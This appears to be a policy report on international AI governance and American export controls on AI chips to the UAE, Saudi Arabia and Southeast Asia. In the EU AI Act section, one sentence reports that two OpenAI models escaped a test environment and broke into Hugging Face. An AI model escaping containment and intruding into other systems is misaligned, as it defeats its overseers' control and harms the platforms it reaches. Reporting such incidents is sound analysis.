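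Its first joint exercise showed that the members were far from able to inspect anything. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that small differences in method could change the results. This would be a serious problem for a treaty, because two AI institutes may test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can weigh uranium in any country and get the same answer.

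Later exercises have moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The network is useful for developing common methods, but it has no power over companies. Its members get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, and some pairs of governments have agreed to test models together.

### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote in August 2025, creating two bodies. A scientific panel of 40 experts writes an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days each year, and each meeting ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both bodies cover only civilian AI.

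The United States had let the resolution pass, but it called for a recorded vote when the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The EU, speaking also for American allies such as Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, welcomed the panel.

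The panel presented its first report at the opening Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI's dangers is clear. But its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

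- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and access to technology.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially children's safety, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

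None of the four restricts what anyone may build. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compared governments' statements in Geneva. It found little in them about keeping AI from endangering peace and security, and a split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights, while a statement for the Group of 77 developing countries and China left them out. The theme most likely to produce commitments was access to the technology.

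The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, and the General Assembly will later decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

Talks on military AI are separate and also slow. A UN expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, but by the end of 2024 it had not agreed on a working description of them (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The group works by consensus.

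### The EU's law for the most capable models

The EU AI Act is the only instrument here that lets an international authority act against the developer of a frontier model. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers outside Europe have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU. The Act probably doesn't cover a company that trains a model but never offers it there, and it exempts military uses.

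Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, gain access to a model for testing, require safety measures and impose fines. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

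The Commission has yet to show that it can use these powers well. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act requires companies to report such incidents, but the Commission still depends on them to do so.

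European legislators have since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. States that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can either apply the same articles to private companies or address the risks from companies in another way.

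The convention leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security work. It sets no threshold for a model's abilities or training compute. A government could therefore sell a partner any number of chips, or share a powerful model with it, without breaching the convention, as long as the partner did not use them to violate people's rights.

### Wassenaar and the missing rule on chips

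The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest existing counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 42 members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, including some computers and chip-making equipment. Each member controls exports of the listed goods under its own law and decides which sales to allow. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and Russia. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made.

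New listings under the Wassenaar Arrangement need consensus, so Russia can block them. Western officials have complained that it has done so regularly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though members still agree on minor changes. Kissinger accepted the same weakness in 1975 to bring France into the nuclear suppliers' talks, but Russia has much less interest in Wassenaar's success than France had in the success of those talks.

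The Wassenaar Arrangement has never adopted a common control aimed at advanced AI chips. The United States imposed its own in October 2022, and the following year Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chip-making equipment under national law. In September 2024 the United States put controls on certain advanced chip-making tools and waived its licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. The waiver partly gets around the need for agreement within the group, because it gives governments a reason to match one another's rules without a vote that Russia could block. It also lets the United States set the common standard and change it alone.

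### Proposals for red lines and a suppliers' club

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow. Their examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list of red lines.

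In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of verifying risks, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The only ban he demanded under international law was on autonomous weapons.

Another idea is a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, describes a study of eight powers, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and the UAE, that found some common ground on testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting incidents. The study's supporters pointed to the treaty banning landmines, which small and medium-sized states and campaign groups pushed through without the largest military powers.

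The landmine ban is a poor model for frontier AI. Many countries used landmines, so a ban without the United States, Russia and China still removed many mines. AI computing power is more concentrated. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A compact without those two countries would cover very little frontier training, though its members could refuse to buy models that did not meet its terms.

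Some export-control specialists have proposed a new supplier group for chips. It could be small because only a few places make the essential parts. American companies design most of the chips, Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply the most important chipmaking machines. The nuclear suppliers' talks in London also started with just seven governments. Members could agree, for example, not to sell more than a certain number of chips to a data centre that refused audits. China would remain outside with its own chip industry, and buyers in poorer countries might see the group as a cartel, as French diplomats feared they would see the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s.

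### A treaty on compute, worked through

The most detailed proposal with thresholds and inspections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if companies build it with present methods. Under its draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the race to build such systems.

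1. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
2. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
3. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations is allowed, but the developer must declare it and accept monitoring.
4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, so that a government cannot quietly build up an undeclared stock.

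The first limit makes sense in light of the second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a year has roughly 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would therefore complete about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. They would need two years to reach the ban, so inspectors can safely ignore anyone with so few chips.

A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform the banned amount of computation in about 28 hours at full speed. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from counting its chips, so they would have to check what the chips were computing without exposing the owner's trade secrets. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done reliably at scale. Undeclared sites would also be a problem, as they were for the IAEA before the Additional Protocol. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and somebody might link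 hundreds of hidden two-server sites over the internet.

The ban's threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, so it would stop the training of models that the EU only regulates. The draft would also restrict research, because better training methods let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. Bilateral chip deals could make such a treaty easier to introduce if they already required buyers to report where their chips were, but a deal that promised the buyer secrecy would make it harder.

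### What the main powers want

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House pool reports, he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". Either wording would cover a treaty with inspectors, though "robust" applies to strict rules of any kind and "globalist" singles out international ones.

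The remark is consistent with the US vote against the UN panel. But the United States does join international statements that promote AI, such as the New Delhi declaration and those of Pax Silica, a coalition it leads on chip supply chains. It has also held talks on AI with China.

In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also urged countries to keep technology development open (Associated Press, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, 2026). China presents itself as the defender of multilateral AI governance, but the openness it calls for includes an end to American chip controls, so common rules backed by China might well include no limits on compute.

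In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help members build their own AI capacity. No Western country signed. Experts at a Brookings dialogue that month thought it was more about appearances than commitments, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The EU is the strongest supporter of binding rules among the large powers. Its delegate in Geneva warned against a race to the bottom, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the EU was looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. But the EU has also joined Pax Silica.

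Most other governments put access first. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as their top priority, while most other groups chose safety. The Group of 77 wants international frameworks that give developing countries a fair say. An AI treaty could in theory copy the NPT's bargain by offering these countries compute in return for accepting limits. But the UN currently has little compute to offer, and a country that wants chips soon is more likely to get them from Washington or Beijing.

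### Which limits a deal could erode

The EU's duties for frontier models are firm enough that any weakening would be noticeable. They bind companies by law, the Commission can enforce them, and a change would show up in the number of investigations, fines or amendments. A chip sale would have little effect on them. They would be at greater risk if the United States offered the EU better access to chips or lower tariffs in return for lenient treatment of American companies.

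National controls on chips and chip-making tools also limit frontier AI, and most bilateral AI deals change these controls. They are only partly multilateral, because a few allies have aligned their rules on tools but have no common rule on chips. The United States can relax its chip rules for a partner without the group consent that India's exemption needed. If allies loosened their own controls in response, or other buyers obtained the same terms, that would be evidence of erosion.

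A bilateral deal could strengthen or undermine the companies' safety commitments and the institutes' joint testing, but neither sets a common standard that a government could break. The summit declarations and the UN Dialogue record only intentions, and the red lines, the compute treaty and the chip suppliers' club are still proposals. For all of these, the AI cases can show at most whether bilateral deals made a future agreement more or less likely, which is harder to establish than a breach.

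## American chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

On 13 May 2025 the United States stopped enforcing a regulation that would have set terms for chip exports to every country. Two days later it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, and one with Saudi Arabia followed in November. The regulation was unilateral, since no other government had agreed to it. But it was general and public, and it shows what each Gulf state could have expected without a special deal.

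### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule let 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, keep buying advanced chips almost freely and capped sales to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them.

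The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the capped group. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out the limits, which counted chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100:

- A company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A country could receive 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
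- A large American cloud company could go beyond these limits if it met strict security and reporting standards. It could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country.
- Even trusted companies could not build the very largest data centres in most of the world.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The rule allowed for bilateral deals, and every capped country could see in advance that an agreement would double its allowance. But it gave capped countries no way to join the favoured group. India and Israel complained about being left out, and Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also excluded. So a general rule with tiers gives countries below the top tier a reason to ask for better terms, just as bilateral deals do.

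The AI diffusion rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, told its officials not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau never issued one, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to. The bureau formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

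When the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule, it removed the planned caps on chip exports but kept its older controls. Since 2023 it had required a licence for advanced chips going to the Gulf and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. Each sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia therefore still needed a licence, and the administration could decide case by case what to ask in return.

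The Carnegie analysts had warned against this approach a week earlier. They expected dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions to overwhelm officials, leading to either lopsided deals or a backlog. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, the Emirati state-backed AI company.

### The Emirati partnership of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, the day the Diffusion Rule's limits would have begun to apply, President Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, would be the largest outside the United States, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is to build it on ten square miles and run it with several American companies. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt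 cluster that will use Nvidia's GB300 chips.

In the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments agree to launch the first gigawatt "while meeting robust US security standards", to ease Emirati investment in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days. The announcement does not give chip numbers or identify the standards. A Reuters report published by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, quotes the White House on two further Emirati commitments. The UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. It would also build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE.

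Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, though neither government has announced this as a commitment. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, a fifth of that total, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis by specialists in Gulf technology. The same analysis equates 35,000 current Nvidia chips with a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the planned 5-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of imports at the reported level, so the 500,000 figure is at least consistent with the plans.

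Licences came slowly. In November 2025, six months after the unveiling, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said its export-control bureau would monitor compliance.

G42 then tried to show that it could meet such requirements. In February 2026 it published plans for an "enhanced assurance framework" to protect American chips in its data centres (The National, 2026). After the two governments' working group met on 26 March, the State Department promised continued chip access "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a secured system for American hardware that was already operating (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen'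 AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). By July a first batch of chips had reached G42, but its size was not public.

### The move to group A:5

On 10 July 2026 the United States put the UAE in Country Group A:5, a category of trusted export partners made up mainly of long-standing allies in Europe and Asia. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies the change by citing Emirati help in the war with Iran, Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and the UAE's progress in controlling sensitive exports.

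The new status would by itself have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. The bureau therefore kept that requirement specifically for the UAE and then exempted a list of approved buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Broad licence exception | State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
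| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | Ordinary rules | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Broad licence exception | No end date |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, which the bureau intends to review favourably | Ordinary rules | |
| Other companies | Licence | Ordinary rules | May apply to join the list |

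If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, they will have to apply for approval again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

Specialists disagree about how much the rule changed. Morgan Lewis says it does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, because anyone not on the list still needs a licence. The Just Security analysis describes "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42, which can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for control because the list includes most of the companies able to build a very large data centre in the country.

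Other American rules on who may use the chips and for what still apply after approval. Companies must refuse a sale if they know the buyer will divert the goods, and an American export control officer remains stationed in the UAE. But officials in Washington no longer have to examine a listed company's order before the chips leave. The bureau expected the change to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods.

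### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has followed the same course as the UAE but has not reached the last step. Its sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. On 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026).

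Humain's approval was the same size as G42's and had the same unpublished security requirements, and the department announced both in one statement. It covered less than 6% of the chips Humain planned to buy over three years. The Musk project alone would need about 175,000 GB300s at the ratio used in the Just Security analysis.

Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services were reportedly using them by summer 2026. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Installation was due to start by the end of 2026, and large-scale work was due to start in mid-2027. Fifty megawatts of this capacity are for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

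Saudi Arabia still needs an American licence for advanced chips and has no approved list like the UAE's. The United States therefore keeps more control over Saudi purchases than over Emirati ones, although the November 2025 approvals treated the Saudi and Emirati companies alike.

The war with Iran has slowed both countries' plans. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers there went offline in early March and were still down when the Just Security analysts wrote in July. They estimated that an average 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took 22 months to connect before the war, slightly faster than in the United States. With a six-month delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, an Emirati site would probably earn less than an American one. Low chip deliveries so far are therefore weak evidence of how strictly Washington applied its conditions.

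### What 100,000 chips can compute

The number of chips matters because a large enough cluster can train a frontier model. Suppose G42 received the 100,000 chips a year that it reportedly sought, each matching an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, and used them all for one training run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Assume the chips average 40% of full speed, because chips in a training run often wait for data or for one another.

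100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is about thirty times the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and about fifteen times the 2 × 10²⁵ that outside estimates give for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers seldom publish exact figures for newer models, but better training methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given ability, so this amount would be ample for a frontier model in 2026. The Diffusion Rule's controls on closed model weights began at 10²⁶ operations.

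The November 2025 approvals were already large enough for this purpose. A GB300 does the work of two to four H100s, depending on the number format, so 35,000 of them equal 70,000 to 140,000 H100s. Even at the lower figure, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country 50,000 H100s over three years, or 100,000 with a government agreement, not counting what trusted American cloud companies installed. The November approvals therefore gave each Gulf state roughly what the old rule offered a country that signed an agreement. The July 2026 exemption went much further, with no numerical limit for the listed buyers.

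Training a frontier model takes researchers as well as compute, and G42 has fewer researchers than the largest American companies. Both Gulf states have also begun to emphasize using AI over training it, and most of the chips on the Abu Dhabi campus may answer users' requests. But a cluster built for that purpose can switch to training, so the main question for control is who decides how the chips are used.

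### Evidence that the deals strengthen control

Supporters of the deals argue that a partner country that buys American chips accepts American conditions, while one that cannot buy them will turn to China. American companies likewise argued against the Diffusion Rule, saying it would push allies towards Chinese suppliers.

The best evidence for this view is the role of American companies in the data centres. They will help operate the Abu Dhabi campus, and eight of them have approval to receive chips there. xAI and an American customer account for much of Humain's announced capacity. Companies with headquarters in the United States have to obey American courts and regulators, so their presence gives Washington a source of information and pressure that it would lack if only local staff ran the data centres.

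G42's secured environment is also a gain, because no international rule required it. Morgan Lewis expects compliance systems like this one to shape what American officials ask of other companies in the region. If they do, a standard written for one buyer could spread through later licences, much as the American demand for full-scope nuclear safeguards spread after 1978. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* already calls the partnership the "gold standard", the usual name for the country's nuclear agreement. The comparison is generous, because the nuclear agreement contains a public ban on enrichment that anyone can check, while the AI framework promises security in general terms, with no published test that outsiders could use to judge whether the UAE has met it.

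There is less evidence that the deals have drawn either partner away from China. The Just Security analysis found that the UAE had made no new security commitments in return for the July rule and had offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It also mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, as a possible reason for earlier American caution. Private concessions may exist, but none have been made public.

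Washington can still use future access to chips as leverage. Humain needs a licence for its next purchase, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. Chips also become outdated, so a partner that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive the departure of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance, including checks on who uses its chips.

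The United States has the most leverage before it delivers the chips. It can refuse to send more, but those already in Abu Dhabi will keep working for years. G42's April 2027 test also concerns ownership more than security. American owners might make the company easier to supervise, but they would not change where the chips are or who else can access them.

### Evidence that they weaken it

The easiest objection to document is that the Commerce Department has not published the requirements it attached to the November 2025 licences. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 and Humain had to accept independent audits, limits on foreign customers or only regular reports, and other exporting countries cannot copy the conditions. The terms of the July rule are public, but the criteria for joining the list are loose. After consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser,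 the commerce secretary decides within 30 days on grounds of national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record.

Congress did not have to approve any of these measures. An American nuclear agreement goes to Congress for a 90-day review, but the executive branch decides on chip licences. The bureau issued the July rule without inviting public comment. In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several bills tightening chip controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill.

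Critics also object that Washington used its leverage to obtain money. The UAE's pledge to match its data centres with ones in the United States is unrelated to preventing misuse. According to the Just Security analysts, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment promises. A government can require both investment and security measures, but if it delays a licence until the money arrives, other buyers may conclude that they can pay for access.

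The Trump family's business interests add to this suspicion. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Just Security analysts put the price at half a billion dollars and note that the purchase came before the chip approvals. The timing does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals, and the administration gives strategic reasons for its decisions, but a later government could cite the connection as grounds for reversing them.

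The most serious technical objection is that Chinese companies could rent chips at the future Emirati hub instead of importing them. Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under Biden, called the hub "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). American export law had allowed such remote access since 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Washington could still restrict a foreign data centre's Chinese customers by attaching a condition to the chip licence. When the July rule ended licences for G42, it removed that condition too.

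A general rule later closed much of this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The July approvals do not override this part of the regulations, so the rule also applies to G42. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

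The rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000 and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year, about the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent that much from each of several unconnected operators.

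This sequence is some evidence for both sides. The exemption for the UAE removed a safeguard before Washington had a replacement, which supports the critics. But the new rule is broader than the licence conditions it replaced, because it covers data centres in every country. Washington can still change the rule alone, and the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the customers.

### Who else has asked for similar terms

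Before July 2026, India was the only country besides the UAE that the United States had named a Major Defense Partner. The Washington Times (2025) compared the UAE's new defence agreement with the one India signed in 2016, which led to licence-free access to many military and dual-use technologies. In effect, the UAE received a version of India's terms with AI chips and a list of approved companies added.

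In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as the UAE's G42, but the two approvals came on the same day, so neither can have served as a precedent for the other. The test of whether the UAE has set a precedent is whether Saudi Arabia obtains the A:5 status that the UAE received in July. The Just Security analysts expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for it, and they doubt that a rule favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia can last. They do not cite a formal request from any of these governments, but their forecast is plausible because Israel objected to its lower rank under the Diffusion Rule even before a neighbour overtook it.

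Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the Emirati rule as the template if it extends comparable treatment to other partners. An approved list for each country would let the United States name the companies it trusts and refuse the rest, which is stricter than the free access that most A:5 members have. But each new list would also add large buyers whose orders no official checks beforehand.

The United States has so far not extended the Emirati terms generally, and its latest rule tightened controls. The November 2026 regulation that limited remote access also began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries can still buy chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Local companies now need a licence and G42 does not, which gives those countries' governments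 a new reason to ask for their own lists of approved buyers.

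## The Pax Silica coalition and chips diverted through partner countries

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip sales to Singapore and Malaysia, because restricted chips have allegedly reached China through both. Singapore is also a founding member of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Any common control on chips would have to work in such countries, since a ban on sales to China achieves little if Chinese companies can buy from a neighbour. Pax Silica might turn Washington's separate deals into shared rules, but so far it has issued three declarations and set no limits on chips.

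### How restricted chips reach China

Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders servers full of AI chips from an American manufacturer. The company names a Malaysian data centre as the user and takes delivery there. A broker then buys the servers, changes the labels and ships them to Shenzhen. The manufacturer has a signed promise about the user and a delivery receipt, but may know nothing about the resale or the shipment to Shenzhen.

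All estimates of chip smuggling are rough because the trade is secret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is twice the number of chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025, though those chips were newer and faster. If one company had all 140,000 in one place, and each matched an Nvidia H100, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed, more than enough to train a frontier model. But smuggled chips are probably spread in small lots among many owners.

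The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the black-market price of roughly $60,000 a chip, that is about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at that rate. This is less than half the think tank's middle estimate but well inside its range. Nvidia has repeatedly said it sees no evidence of large-scale diversion.

Criminal cases give smaller but firmer numbers. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a Houston company pleaded guilty. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with helping to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants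 set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. If so, a visit to a data centre proves little unless inspectors can identify individual chips.

### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was part of a Chinese gaming business until 2023. It then became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology, and that the US Commerce Department was looking into whether it had helped Chinese companies evade American controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating. Nvidia said its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites, found the chips where they should be and seen no reason to think that the company had diverted any.

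The purchases and the investigations are well documented, but diversion to China remains an allegation. The allegation covers two kinds of conduct that American law treated differently. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, while keeping them in Malaysia or Indonesia and renting them to Chinese customers was generally legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. Either would give a Chinese developer the use of the chips, so the control could have failed even if Nvidia's inspection was accurate.

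Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) reported that the company had reinstated him by 23 November and that the US government had given its views beforehand. The scandal raised suspicions of Chinese espionage, but neither the resignation nor the suspicions show that Nvidia knowingly sold chips to a smuggler. Shipping records, serial numbers or internal messages would be much better evidence. Huang's return also weakens the hope that new management would make Nvidia stricter about its customers.

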